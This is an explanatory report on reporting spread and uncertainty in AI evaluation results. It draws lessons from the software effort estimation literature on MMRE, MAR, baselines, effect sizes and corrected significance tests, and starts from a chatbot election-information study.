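# Reporting variability alongside typical results in AI evaluation, with lessons from software effort estimation

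## Typical results, spread and uncertainty

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators give the model a set of questions or tasks, score its answers and usually publish the average. The average doesn't show how much individual results vary, or how much the average itself would change if they repeated the whole test. Researchers in software effort estimation, who study how to predict the work-hours a software project or task will take, faced the same problem long before chatbots existed. They tried several remedies, some of which suit AI evaluation better than others.

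Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put common voter questions to seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Dewey took the wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated in an October sample. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

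The overall figure of 14% doesn't describe any of those three services. If each of the seven services supplied the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%. The overall figure therefore understates the risk for somebody who asks Claude by more than half, and for users of the other four, it is roughly double the average risk. Gardner likewise concludes from the data that the choice of platform matters more than the choice of question.

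### How an effort study and a benchmark arrive at an average

In an effort-estimation study, a researcher usually starts by collecting records of finished projects, with facts about each one (such as its size or programming language) and the work-hours it took. A method then uses the facts to estimate the hours for each project. The method may be a formula fitted to other projects, a search for the most similar earlier project, or an experienced developer's judgement. Jørgensen and Shepperd, in *A Systematic Review of Software Development Cost Estimation Studies*, sorted 304 journal papers by method, using eleven named categories, including neural networks. (They use "cost" and "effort" interchangeably, since effort is the main cost of a software project.) The researcher subtracts each estimate from the actual hours to get the project's residual, then averages the residuals in some way that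 ignores their sign. The method with the smallest average error is ranked best. *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation* (2021) describes a comparison of this kind between two methods and random guessing.

Jørgensen, in *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy*, complains that software effort estimation has no agreed definition of "estimate". Some people use it to mean the planned or budgeted hours, others the most likely number of hours, and others the number that the project has an even chance of staying under. A 30% overrun is a management problem if the estimate was the budget, but it may not be a problem if the estimate was the most likely figure and the manager had added a buffer.

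A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, for AI models. The evaluator puts each item in a prompt, which is the text the model receives, along with instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. A grader then scores the model's answer, most often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The grader can be an answer key, a program that runs the model's code, a person or a second AI model. A run is one complete pass of a fixed model over all the items, and the benchmark score is the average item score in that run. The score depends a good deal on the grader's rule. In the election test, either of two error rates could have been reported as the main result: 13.9% of the October voting answers were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, but only 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

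Neither field has drawn much on other disciplines for advice on handling these averages. Jørgensen and Shepperd checked the reference lists of 30 randomly chosen estimation papers. The typical paper cited estimation studies from only three journals, and few papers cited research on forecasting in other disciplines. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) similarly argues that AI evaluators have largely ignored research from other sciences on planning and analysing experiments, and that industry practice is to print the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be noise.

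### Two systems with the same mean

A small invented example can define the statistical terms. Two systems, A and B, each estimate the hours needed for the same nine tasks. The table lists how many hours each estimate was off by, in either direction, from smallest to largest.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, in hours | 14, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24, 26 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 14, 40, 90 |
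| Mean | 20 | 20 |
| Median | 20 | 8 |
| Interquartile range | 4 | 9 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8 | 28.6 |
| Standard error of the mean | 1.3 | 9.5 |

The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number. Both columns add up to 180 hours over nine tasks, so both means are 20. Effort researchers call the average size of the residuals the mean absolute residual (MAR). The median is the middle value when the values are sorted. A's median is also 20. B's is 8, well below its mean, because two very large misses raise the mean but barely affect the median. Without the 90-hour miss, B's mean would fall from 20 to about 11, and its median only from 8 to 7.5.

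The interquartile range and the standard deviation both measure dispersion, that is, how widely the individual results spread around the typical one. To get the interquartile range, go a quarter of the way up the ordered list and then three quarters of the way up, and subtract the lower value from the higher. With nine values these are the third and the seventh, so B's range is 14 − 5 = 9. It covers the middle half of the results and ignores the extremes, which is why B's 90-hour miss leaves no trace in it. The standard deviation uses every value. One takes the distance of each value from the mean, squares it, adds up the squares, divides by one less than the number of values and takes the square root:

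s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) )

Here xᵢ is one value, x̄ the mean and n the number of values. Squaring gives large distances from the mean a heavy weight. The 90-hour miss in B's column alone accounts for about three quarters of the sum.

Suppose somebody repeated the whole study many times, each time with nine fresh tasks, and recorded the mean of each study. The standard error is the standard deviation of those means, which is partly why the two terms are easy to confuse. The formula s/√n estimates it from a single study, provided that the tasks are independent draws from the same source. With nine tasks, B's standard error is 28.6/√9, or about 9.5 hours.

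*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist that asks authors to state which of the two an error bar shows. This is a reasonable request because "20 ± 28.6" and "20 ± 9.5" are both correct but would give readers quite different ideas of system B. The checklist also warns against using symmetric error bars on skewed data when the bars reach impossible values. B's longer bar extends down to −8.6 hours, although the size of an error cannot be negative.

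### Three questions

Behind the rows of the table are three questions that reports of results often run together.

The mean and the median both describe the typical result, and for system B they differ by a factor of more than two. Which one is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. A firm that pays for every missed hour across hundreds of tasks cares about the total, and therefore the mean, so it should be indifferent between A and B. Someone who wants to know what will probably happen on one ordinary task is better served by the median, and by that measure B looks much better than A.

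B's errors vary more than A's. A never misses by more than 26 hours. B is within 14 hours on seven of the nine tasks but misses the other two by 40 and 90 hours. A small contractor that could not survive a 90-hour error has good reason to prefer A, even though A's median error is worse and its mean error is no better.

The standard error measures the precision of the figure for the typical result, and it depends on how much data there is. With 900 tasks instead of nine, and the same mix of easy and hard ones, B's standard error would shrink from 9.5 hours to about 1. Its standard deviation would stay near 28.6 hours, because the occasional disaster is a feature of the system, and more data would describe it better without making it rarer. For the same reason, a prediction interval, which gives a range for the next single result, stays wide however large the study gets.

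Gardner's figures for the election test give the typical result (13.9%) and some information about variation. Results differed between chatbots and between languages. Voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, against 14% for the same questions in English. This 14% and the headline 13.9% measure different things and are close only by coincidence. The announcement gives no measure of precision. It reports a total of 151,872 answers to all kinds of question, but not the number of October voting answers for each chatbot.

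For answers that are either right or wrong, as Miller notes, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of answers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) ran a comparable election test with 400 answers from each model, on prompts fitted to ten states. If Claude's one in three rested on 400 answers, its standard error would be 2.4 percentage points. On 25 answers it would be 9.4. The gap between Claude and Copilot is about 8 points. If the two samples are separate, the standard error of that gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is 3.2 points with 400 answers each and 12.8 with 25. The order of the two chatbots would be fairly secure with 400 answers each, but with 25 it could easily be due to chance. Both calculations assume that the answers are independent, which is optimistic if Dewey put near-identical questions about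 many races.

### Where the two fields differ

The terms above come from general statistics and apply to both fields. But the two fields have different kinds of data, which limits how much AI evaluators can copy from software effort estimation.

Errors in effort estimation are continuous, so an estimate can miss by 3 hours or by 3,000. They also tend to be skewed, with a long tail of large values on one side, as in system B. Actual effort cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, and Jørgensen notes that the software projects with the most influence on a fitted formula are often those that took unusually many hours. For data like these, the mean, the median and the measures of dispersion each give different information, so it is useful to report several of them.

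Most benchmark items are scored either 0 or 1, which makes the median and measures of spread much less informative. The median is 1 for any model that gets more than half of the items right. The interquartile range is useless, since it is 1 for a model at 70% and 0 for a model at 80%. The standard deviation over a large set of items adds nothing to the score p, because it is √(p(1 − p)). On such a benchmark, two models with the same mean cannot have different spreads over the items, as A and B do. Benchmarks that give partial credit are among the exceptions.

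One run with one answer per item cannot show how much of the variation in a model's item scores comes from differences between items and how much comes from luck. Suppose two models both score 50% on 100 items. One always solves the same 50 items and fails the others, while the other has an even chance on every item in every run. After a single run, their lists of zeros and ones look alike. If the evaluator runs them again, the first model scores 50% again, while the second model's score moves up or down by about 5 points from run to run. Miller writes the score on an item as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's average score on that item over many attempts and εᵢ is the luck of one attempt. All the variation in the first model's item scores comes from xᵢ, and all the variation in the second's comes from εᵢ. New prompts, a different grader or training the same model again can also shift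 the results, and a single run doesn't show these shifts either.

An effort estimate can alter the effort it predicts. Jørgensen gives the example of a supplier who prices a job on an estimate of 1,000 hours and soon finds that this was far too low. The supplier can save hours by making the program less robust or maintainable, which makes the estimate look more accurate than it was. Jørgensen also knew a company that rewarded its project leaders for accurate estimates. They learned to estimate high and use any leftover time to polish the product, so measured accuracy improved while productivity fell. A fixed answer key avoids this problem because the right answer to a mathematics item stays the same whatever the model replies.

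The remaining difference is scale, which shaped the history of effort research more than the other differences did. Benchmark items usually count equally, at one point each. Software projects range from a few days' work to many person-years, so a 50-hour error can be disastrous on one project and negligible on another, and an average error in hours mostly reflects the largest projects in the dataset. The obvious fix was to divide each error by the project's actual hours before averaging. The result, called the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE), became the field's usual measure of accuracy.

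## Why average relative error misled effort researchers

Retellings of this history sometimes confuse MMRE with mean absolute error, which effort researchers call MAR, and say that MAR was the measure that failed. Researchers lost confidence in MMRE, and several later recommended MAR as a replacement. *An empirical evaluation of ensemble adjustment methods for analogy-based effort estimation* (2017), for example, rejects MMRE as biased and uses MAR.

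### Relative error and its asymmetry

For a single project, the magnitude of relative error (MRE) is

MRE = |actual − estimate| / actual

and MMRE is the mean of this figure over all the projects in a study. Forecasters in other fields call the same measure the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). Jørgensen traces the name MMRE to Conte, Dunsmore and Shen, who seem to have brought it into software research in 1985. He suspects that the unusual name helped to keep effort researchers from finding what forecasters had already written about the measure. The same three authors introduced pred(25), the percentage of estimates that fall within 25% of the actual hours.

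Dividing by the actual hours puts small and large projects on the same footing. It also gives the same result whether a company records hours or months, as Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd note in *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*. Researchers also thought they could compare MMRE across datasets and across very different kinds of estimation method. Their pass marks, usually credited to Conte and his co-authors, were an MMRE of at most 0.25 (0.2 in some citations) and a pred(25) of at least 75. Jørgensen checked the 1985 paper and found no evidence for these numbers, only undocumented claims, such as that most researchers accepted the mark for pred(25).

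MRE is higher for an overestimate than for an underestimate that is wrong by the same factor. If a job takes 10 hours and the estimate was 100, the error is 90 hours and the MRE is 90/10, or 900%. If a job takes 100 hours and the estimate was 10, the error is again 90 hours and the estimate is again wrong by a factor of ten, but the MRE is only 90%. Since nobody estimates less than zero hours, an underestimate can never have an MRE above 100%, while an overestimate's MRE has no upper limit.

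One large overestimate on a small job can therefore outweigh all the other estimates in a study. If a method estimates nine of ten projects perfectly but puts the tenth, a 10-hour job, at 100 hours, its MMRE is 90%. A useless method that estimates every project at a tenth of its actual hours has the same MMRE.

The asymmetry matters for less extreme errors too. Jørgensen gives the example of a project estimated at 1,000 hours. If it takes 3,000 hours, the MRE is 67%. If it takes 590 hours, the MRE is 69%, so by this measure the estimate was more accurate when the project took three times as long as planned. Jørgensen doubts that people in the industry would agree. One project manager told him that overestimating by 20% was much more accurate than underestimating by 20%, because a project with hours to spare can easily use them up. MMRE therefore penalises underestimates less than overestimates,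 although managers tend to mind underestimates more.

Dividing by the estimate instead would reverse the problem, since the 10-hour job would score 90% and the 100-hour job 900%. Balanced relative error divides by the smaller of the two numbers and treats both jobs alike. The logarithm of estimate/actual also gives both errors the same size, at 2.3 for one job and −2.3 for the other. In *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, Tofallis (2015) recommends this logarithm to business forecasters. He found that choosing methods by MAPE systematically favors those that predict too low. In his simulations, the logarithm was far better for choosing between methods when errors grew in proportion to the quantity forecast.

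### The ratio behind both measures

Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001), in *What accuracy statistics really measure*, explain MMRE and pred(25) through a single ratio:

z = estimate / actual

A perfect estimate has z = 1, an estimate of twice the actual hours has z = 2, and an estimate of half has z = 0.5. A project's MRE is |z − 1|, so MMRE is the average distance of z from 1. Kitchenham and colleagues conclude that MMRE measures the spread of z, and they describe pred(25) as a measure of the kurtosis of z, or how sharply the values peak around the centre. Pred(25) also does not reflect the size of any miss outside the 25% band, so an estimate that is 26% off counts the same as one that is 260% off.

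If z followed a normal distribution (the symmetric bell curve) with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, the two measures would be tied together. In a large sample,

MMRE ≈ σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

so σ is about 1.25 times the MMRE. The worked example in the 2001 paper has this backwards. Kitchenham and colleagues start from an MMRE of 0.5 and divide by 1.25 where they should multiply, which gives a standard deviation of 0.40 and puts 46% of estimates within 25% of the actual hours. The right standard deviation is about 0.63. A band of 0.25 on either side of the mean then reaches only 0.4 standard deviations each way and contains about 31% of estimates. Their other results don't depend on this example.

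The corrected formula also shows that the two customary pass marks are inconsistent. If z is normally distributed, an MMRE of 0.25 implies a pred(25) of about 58, well below 75. Kitchenham and colleagues point out that real values of z are not normally distributed, because they cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit.

"Spread" and "peakedness" are useful but inexact labels for what MMRE and pred(25) measure, because both also depend on where z is centred. A method that always estimates double the actual hours has z = 2 on every project, so its z values have no spread, yet its MMRE is 100% and its pred(25) is 0. Kitchenham and colleagues recognise this problem for MMRE, and it is one of their reasons for wanting researchers to look at the whole distribution. A researcher who had only the doubling method's MMRE would reject it, but a plot of its results would show that halving the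 estimates makes them perfect.

### Three methods on the same projects

Kitchenham and colleagues then used 81 projects from the software researcher Jean-Marc Desharnais to show that the two measures can conflict. They estimated effort from a project's size in function points, a count based on what the software does for its users, and fitted the relationship in three ways. Ordinary least squares minimises the squared errors in hours, and median regression minimises the absolute errors. Log regression applies least squares to the logarithms of effort and size, and the researchers converted its estimates back to hours.

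| | Least squares | Median regression | Log regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRE | 0.697 | 0.652 | 0.599 |
| pred(25) | 42 | 42 | 37 |
| Mean of z | 1.463 | 1.384 | 1.251 |
| Geometric mean of z | 1.166 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Median of z | 1.045 | 1.000 | 0.904 |

Log regression has the best MMRE and the worst pred(25), though the gap in pred(25) is only five percentage points, or about four of the 81 projects. Kitchenham and colleagues fitted and tested each method on the same 81 projects, so the table shows how well the formulas fit old data and may overstate how accurately all three would forecast new projects.

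The last three rows help to explain the disagreement. Median regression has a median z of exactly 1, and log regression has a geometric mean z of exactly 1 (the geometric mean of n values is the nth root of their product). Each result follows from how the method fits its formula, so whether a method looks biased depends on which average of z the reader checks. By the median, log regression tends to estimate low, because more than half of its estimates fall short of the actual hours. It also has the best MMRE, as one would expect, since MMRE penalizes underestimates less than overestimates.

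Significance tests also conflicted. When the researchers compared relative errors project by project, log regression was significantly better than the other two methods (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference in fewer than one in a hundred studies). When they compared absolute errors in hours, the three methods did not differ significantly. Both tests used the same estimates and projects, so log regression's apparent advantage came from dividing by the actual hours.

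Kitchenham and colleagues recommend publishing boxplots alongside such tests. In a boxplot, a box covers the middle half of the values, a line inside it marks the median, and tails extend towards the more extreme values, with outliers shown as separate points. If the median of z lies away from 1, the method is biased. A long box means that ordinary estimates vary a lot, and long tails beside a short box mean that most estimates are similar but a few are far off. For the Desharnais projects, the boxplots of z show both log regression's marginal advantage in spread and its tendency to estimate low. Boxplots of the residuals in hours were more symmetric than those of z, but Kitchenham and colleagues accept either kind.

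### Tests with a known right answer

With real projects, nobody knows the true formula, so when two accuracy measures give conflicting results, researchers can't tell which is wrong. In a simulation, researchers generate the data and therefore know which model is best. *A simulation study of the model evaluation criterion MMRE* (Foss, Stensrud and colleagues, 2003) used this approach and found that MMRE does not always select the best model. According to Myrtveit and colleagues, the simulation compared pairs of linear models, and several other common accuracy measures also failed to pick the better one consistently.

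The published wording is milder than that of the working paper, *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002), which states flatly that MMRE "does not select the best model" and calls 15 to 25 years of results on prediction models unreliable. The 2003 version expresses only "some doubt" about studies that compared competing models. The milder version seems fairer, since a measure that sometimes picks the wrong model will also often pick the right one, especially when one model is much better than the other.

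An example from Jørgensen, in *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, helps to show why MMRE favours low estimates. He imagines a project that a team could repeat many times without learning anything. The hours it takes vary from one repetition to the next and follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a normal one. Such a distribution has a long tail of expensive outcomes. The most likely effort, or mode, is 162 hours, the median is 209 and the mean is 236. Three estimators know this distribution perfectly, and each always gives one of these three numbers. In the long run, they would get the following scores:

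| Estimate given every time | MMRE | MAR | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 hours (mode) | 38% | 99 hours | 146 hours |
| 209 hours (median) | 43% | 90 hours | 129 hours |
| 236 hours (mean) | 50% | 93 hours | 126 hours |

The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error. All three estimators know the same things about the project, yet each measure ranks a different one best. The estimator who says 162 hours has the best MMRE, even though the project takes longer than that about 69% of the time. This happens because MMRE divides each error by the actual hours. If the project finishes quickly, the estimate is too high and the small divisor makes the relative error large. If the project runs long, the estimate is too low, but the large divisor keeps the relative error down. Lowering the estimate therefore reduces the large relative errors and increases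 only the small ones.

This preference would show up in studies of ordinary size. If researchers compared the 209-hour and 162-hour estimators on 81 independent projects of this kind, the lower estimates would have the better MMRE about 95% of the time. In a larger study, they would have the better MMRE even more often, because the problem is the measure, not sampling noise.

Researchers often measure bias as the mean of (actual − estimate)/actual, which has the same flaw. In Jørgensen's simulation of 10,000 repetitions, perfect estimates of the mean appeared 28% too high. To appear unbiased, an estimator would have to estimate about 185 hours, which is not the mean, median or mode.

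Replacing MMRE would not have settled which estimation method is best. Some studies had found regression better than estimation by analogy, which bases estimates on the effort spent on similar past projects, and others had found the opposite. Researchers usually computed an accuracy measure on a single dataset, leaving out one project at a time and estimating its effort from the rest. Myrtveit and colleagues ran simulations and concluded that this whole procedure was unreliable. With small datasets, a study could reach the wrong conclusion even with a sound measure.

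### When MMRE is the right measure

The table for the imagined project also gives a reason to defend MMRE, because the estimator who did best by it gave the most likely effort, which is a sensible thing to ask for. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022), in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, show that this applies beyond the example. If effort is roughly log-normal, which they consider reasonable for much software work, MMRE is a proper measure for estimates of the most likely effort. It remains improper for estimates of the median or the mean.

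The estimate with the lowest expected absolute error is the median of the possible outcomes. The estimate with the lowest expected relative error is the median after weighting each possible outcome x by 1/x. If the logarithm of effort is normal with mean μ and variance σ², this weighting shifts the distribution of the logarithm down by σ². The best estimate for relative error is therefore e^(μ − σ²), which is the mode of the original log-normal distribution. The median, e^μ, and the mean, e^(μ + σ²/2), are both higher.

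A few years earlier, in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, Jørgensen (2019) gave the same reweighted median as the estimate that minimises MRE, but wrote that it has no intuitive meaning. Forecasters had already found an intuitive meaning for the log-normal case, where the mode minimises MAPE. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) credits Stephan Kolassa with pointing this out in 2016.

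The defence depends heavily on the log-normal shape, as another of Jørgensen's examples can show. When two dice are thrown and the results multiplied, the mean product is 12.25, the median is 10, and the most common products are 6 and 12. Across the 36 combinations, a constant guess of 6 has an MMRE of 72%, but a guess of 4 has 65%, the lowest possible, even though the product is 4 in only three combinations and higher in 28. A guess of the median has an MMRE of 108%, which is worse than the 100% for a guess of zero, an impossible product.

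The defence also does little to justify older comparisons of estimation methods, since many of those methods don't estimate the most likely effort. Least squares estimates the mean. Log regression estimates the median when effort is log-normal, and so does an analogy method that takes the median of many similar projects. If researchers rank such methods by MMRE, the method that comes first may simply be the one that estimates the lowest of these quantities.

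### Matching the score to the estimate

Jørgensen argues in the 2019 paper that the error measure should suit the kind of estimate requested. Absolute error suits the median, squared error suits the mean, and a measure such as pred(25), which counts estimates that come close enough, suits the most likely value. He illustrated this with data from 28 software professionals who had estimated the most likely effort for the same 30 maintenance tasks. One of them tied for third place on pred(25) but had the largest mean absolute error in the group. Calling this person a good or bad estimator would be misleading without saying what the estimates were for.

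The kind of estimate needed usually depends on its purpose. A company that sets a yearly budget by adding up the estimates for a hundred projects like the imagined one needs the mean. Using the median for each project would leave the budget about 11% short on average, and using the most likely value would leave it about 31% short. A developer who tells a colleague how long a task will probably take may reasonably give the most likely value.

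Benchmark scores can also reward something other than what the reader wants to know, although most don't divide errors by a true value and so don't favor low estimates as MMRE does. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing when unsure can then raise a model's score but can't lower it. The average measures how many questions the model gets right, but it is a poor guide for someone who wants the model that makes the fewest false statements.

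MAR avoids the division that caused MMRE's problems, but it depends on project size, which MMRE was meant to adjust for. An average miss of 90 hours is hard to interpret on its own, so standardised accuracy compares it with the error that random guessing would produce on the same projects.

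## Baselines and effect sizes

In *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation*, Martin Shepperd and Stephen MacDonell set out three questions for any study of estimation methods: does the method beat random guessing, could its lead over another method be due to chance, and is that lead large enough to matter in practice? They re-examined three published studies, one for each question, and found an unsafe conclusion in every one. Shepperd had co-written all three, and he used his own work to show that he was as "culpable" as anyone else. The studies were not chosen at random, so they cannot show how common such mistakes were.

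### Better than guessing

Random guessing has an exact meaning here. To guess the effort of one project, pick another project from the dataset at random and use its actual hours. Do this for every project, work out the mean absolute residual (MAR), and repeat the whole procedure about 1,000 times. The average over these runs, MAR_guess, is the baseline for standardised accuracy (SA):

SA = (1 − MAR_method / MAR_guess) × 100

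A perfect method has an SA of 100%, a method no better than guessing has an SA of 0%, and a worse one has a negative SA. The 1,000 runs also show how well guessing can do by luck. Shepperd and MacDonell want a method to beat at least 95% of the runs before anyone accepts that it is predicting at all.

Shepperd and MacDonell's first example used the Atkinson dataset, which they list as having 16 telecoms projects. The original study had compared a form of estimation by analogy with a method that pulls unusual values towards the average. The second method had the lower MAR, 291.6 against 331.6, but both did worse than the typical guessing run, which had a MAR of 283.0. Their SAs were therefore −17% for the analogy method and −3% for the second method. To beat 95% of the guessing runs, a method would have needed an SA of about 26%. Shepperd and MacDonell add that both methods used past projects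 in a non-standard way, so the result doesn't show that estimation by analogy performs badly in general.

Even the 95% threshold is easier to pass than it looks. Random guessing has a larger error than always answering with the dataset's average, although Shepperd and MacDonell write that the two errors converge. The long-run MAR of random guessing is the average difference in effort between all pairs of projects, and a random guess is often far too high for a small project or far too low for a large one. If effort followed a bell curve, always answering with the mean would give an SA of about 29% without using any information about the project being estimated. For skewed data, the median is an even stronger baseline because it minimises absolute error.

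Deep-SE is a neural network that reads the description of a programming task and predicts its story points, a unit many software teams use to rate effort. A 2019 study reported that it beat both the mean and median baselines on all 16 projects. When Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022) repeated the evaluation in *Agile Effort Estimation*, Deep-SE beat the median baseline on only eight.

Most of the change came from the baseline. On one project, Deep-SE's mean absolute error rose slightly, from 1.36 story points in the original study to 1.41 in the repeat, while the error of the baseline, which always predicts the median, fell from 1.84 to 1.28. That baseline involves no randomness, so its error on the same data should not change. Tawosi and colleagues concluded that the original code had probably miscalculated the baseline errors. When they added a second dataset of 26 projects, Deep-SE beat the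 median by a statistically significant margin in eight of 42 comparisons across both datasets. They also corrected a bug in the error calculation for a later system, GPT2SP. After the correction, GPT2SP significantly beat the median on three of 16 projects.

### Beyond chance

For the second question, Shepperd and MacDonell returned to a 1997 study of 18 projects from the Telecom1 dataset. The study had concluded that analogy was better than stepwise regression, which builds a formula by adding or removing one project feature at a time. Analogy had an MMRE of 38.8%, against 85.6% for regression, but regression was slightly better by MAR, at 124.7 against 136.0. One project, with an actual effort of 992 and an analogy estimate of 123, helps to explain the conflict. That error accounts for more than a third of analogy's total absolute error, but only about an eighth of its total relative error,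 because MMRE divides it by 992.

The gap in MAR could easily be due to chance. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the two sets of residuals, gave p = 0.714. Shepperd and MacDonell concluded from this that there was very probably no difference between the methods. That conclusion is too strong, because with 18 projects the test could have missed a large difference. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends a stricter procedure for claiming that two methods perform equally well. The researcher decides beforehand on the largest gap that would still count as "the same", and then checks that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

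Chance is also one reason studies disagreed about which method was best. Shepperd and MacDonell cite a review of 20 studies comparing regression with analogy, of which nine favoured analogy, seven favoured regression and four favoured neither. Myrtveit and colleagues showed how such a split can arise by simulating 1,000 samples of 40 projects each. They used a formula of the same form as the one their regression fitted, so regression should have performed best.

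Regression won by MAR in 84.6% of the samples. A researcher with only one sample who ranked the methods by MAR without a significance test would have chosen the wrong one about 15% of the time. Twenty such studies would produce about three wrong results, too few to explain analogy's nine wins. But many researchers used MMRE, by which analogy won in 99.4% of the samples. When Myrtveit and colleagues divided each error by the estimate instead of the actual effort, regression won in 97.2%.

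The simulation gave analogy one advantage, because the researchers tuned analogy to each measure before using that measure for the ranking. Real projects also may not follow the regression formula, so some of analogy's nine wins may have been legitimate.

### Repeated splits of the same data

A researcher with only one dataset can split it into training and test projects many times, which seems to provide many studies. In *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, Ihsine and Ihsine (2026) tested whether a weighted average of the estimates from three methods would beat the single method that had looked best on the training projects. They made 100 random splits of each of four public datasets, which contain between 63 and 499 projects each. In every split, they fitted the methods to 70% of the projects and tested them on the other 30%.

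One of their rules sets the weights according to how large each method's errors are and how often the methods err together. It won 75 of the 100 splits on the Desharnais dataset and 83 on each of the China and Maxwell datasets. It reduced the average error, measured on the logarithm of effort, by 6.9% on Desharnais, 1.4% on China and 5.2% on Maxwell.

Winning 83 of 100 splits would be almost impossible by luck if the splits were independent, but they all reuse the same projects, and any two training sets share about 70% of their projects. If a dataset happens to contain several projects that suit the rule, they will help it in many of the splits. Treating the splits as independent is a mistake that Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication. He gives the example of a researcher who simulates a computer network once, records the delays of a million data packets and treats them as a million independent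 results, when the whole simulation should count as one.

An ordinary t-test divides the mean difference between two methods by its standard error, √(σ²/J), where J is the number of splits and σ² is the variance of the difference from split to split. Ihsine and Ihsine used a corrected version devised by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio:

t = δ̄ / √( (1/J + n₂/n₁) × σ² )

Here δ̄ is the mean difference, n₁ the number of training projects and n₂ the number of test projects. With 100 splits into 70% training and 30% test projects, the sum in the inner brackets is 0.44 instead of 0.01, which makes the standard error 6.6 times as large. More splits would bring 1/J closer to zero but not change n₂/n₁.

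On the Desharnais projects, the rule lowered the log error by 0.030, with a corrected 95% interval from −0.030 to 0.090. Without the correction, the interval would have run from about 0.021 to 0.039, and the gain would have looked statistically reliable. After correction, none of the gains on the three datasets was distinguishable from zero. The correction is known to be conservative, so the rule may still offer a small real benefit.

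The corrected test did detect a large effect on the fourth dataset. Its 145 projects had estimates that people made at the time, which were far more accurate than those from the three fitted methods. An equal-weight average of all four estimates was less accurate than the human estimate in every split. Averaging raised the log error from 0.239 to 0.455, so the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 1.58 instead of 1.27.

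### Large enough to matter

To judge the size of an improvement, Shepperd and MacDonell use a measure called Glass's Δ:

Δ = (MAR_method − MAR_guess) / s_guess

The divisor, s_guess, is a standard deviation for random guessing. A method that does better than guessing has a negative Δ by this formula, but they report only the absolute value. Following the psychologist Jacob Cohen, they call values near 0.2 small, near 0.5 medium and near 0.8 large. To compare two methods, they replace guessing in the formula with the older method.

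Their example is a 2002 study that tried to improve estimation by analogy on 77 of the Desharnais projects. The basic method averaged the effort of the two most similar past projects. One variant searched for the best set of project features for judging similarity, and another also searched for past projects to leave out.

| | MAR, in hours | SA | Δ with a divisor of 4,220 | Δ with a divisor of 360 |
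|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4,149 | 0% | – | – |
| Basic analogy | 2,265 | 45.4% | 0.45 | 5.2 |
| With feature search | 1,794 | 56.8% | 0.56 | 6.5 |
| With feature and project search | 1,346 | 67.6% | 0.66 | 7.8 |

The two Δ columns differ by a factor of nearly 12 because they use different standard deviations. Shepperd and MacDonell divided by 4,220 hours, the standard deviation of a guesser's absolute error across projects. But they define the divisor as the "sample standard deviation of the random guessing strategy", which a reader could take to mean the standard deviation of the average error across guessing runs. The best 5% of runs had an MAR below 3,556 hours, which is 593 hours below the mean. Assuming a normal distribution, that cutoff is 1.645 standard deviations from the mean, so the standard deviation across runs is about 360 hours.

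With the first divisor, the best method has a medium effect, which Shepperd and MacDonell call sobering. With the second, even the basic method has an effect more than six times what Cohen called large. The second divisor also shrinks as the dataset grows. With four times as many projects, the average error would vary half as much between runs, so Δ would double, although the method would be no better at estimating any project.

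The project-to-project standard deviation avoids this problem, but a dataset that mixes small jobs with very large ones will have a large standard deviation and therefore a small Δ. This affects the comparison that Shepperd and MacDonell cared about most. The feature search improved significantly on basic analogy (p = 0.035), but its Δ was only 0.177, below the threshold for a small effect, and they dismissed the result as significant but not interesting. But the search cut the average miss by 471 hours, or 21%. This is about three months of one person's work per project, which could well matter to someone planning staffing.

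Krishnamachari advises readers to treat Cohen's labels as rough guides. He recommends that researchers report the difference in natural units first, then the percentage change and a confidence interval, and finally the significance test.

### How often one method beats another

The Vargha–Delaney statistic, A12, avoids standard deviations altogether. Take every possible pair of one error from the first method and one from the second. A12 is the share of pairs in which the first method's error is larger, with a tie counting as half:

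A12 = (number of pairs with x > y + ½ × number of pairs with x = y) / (m × n)

Here x is an error from the first method, y is an error from the second, and m and n are the numbers of errors. A value of 0.5 means that neither method tends to have larger errors.

Systems A and B from the start of this report both missed by 20 hours on average, so a Δ between them would be zero. Comparing each of A's nine errors with each of B's nine gives 81 pairs. A's error is larger in 62 of these and equal in one, so A12 is 62.5/81, or 0.77, which means B usually makes the smaller error. But A12 uses only the order of the errors, so B's worst miss would count the same at 900 hours as it does at 90.

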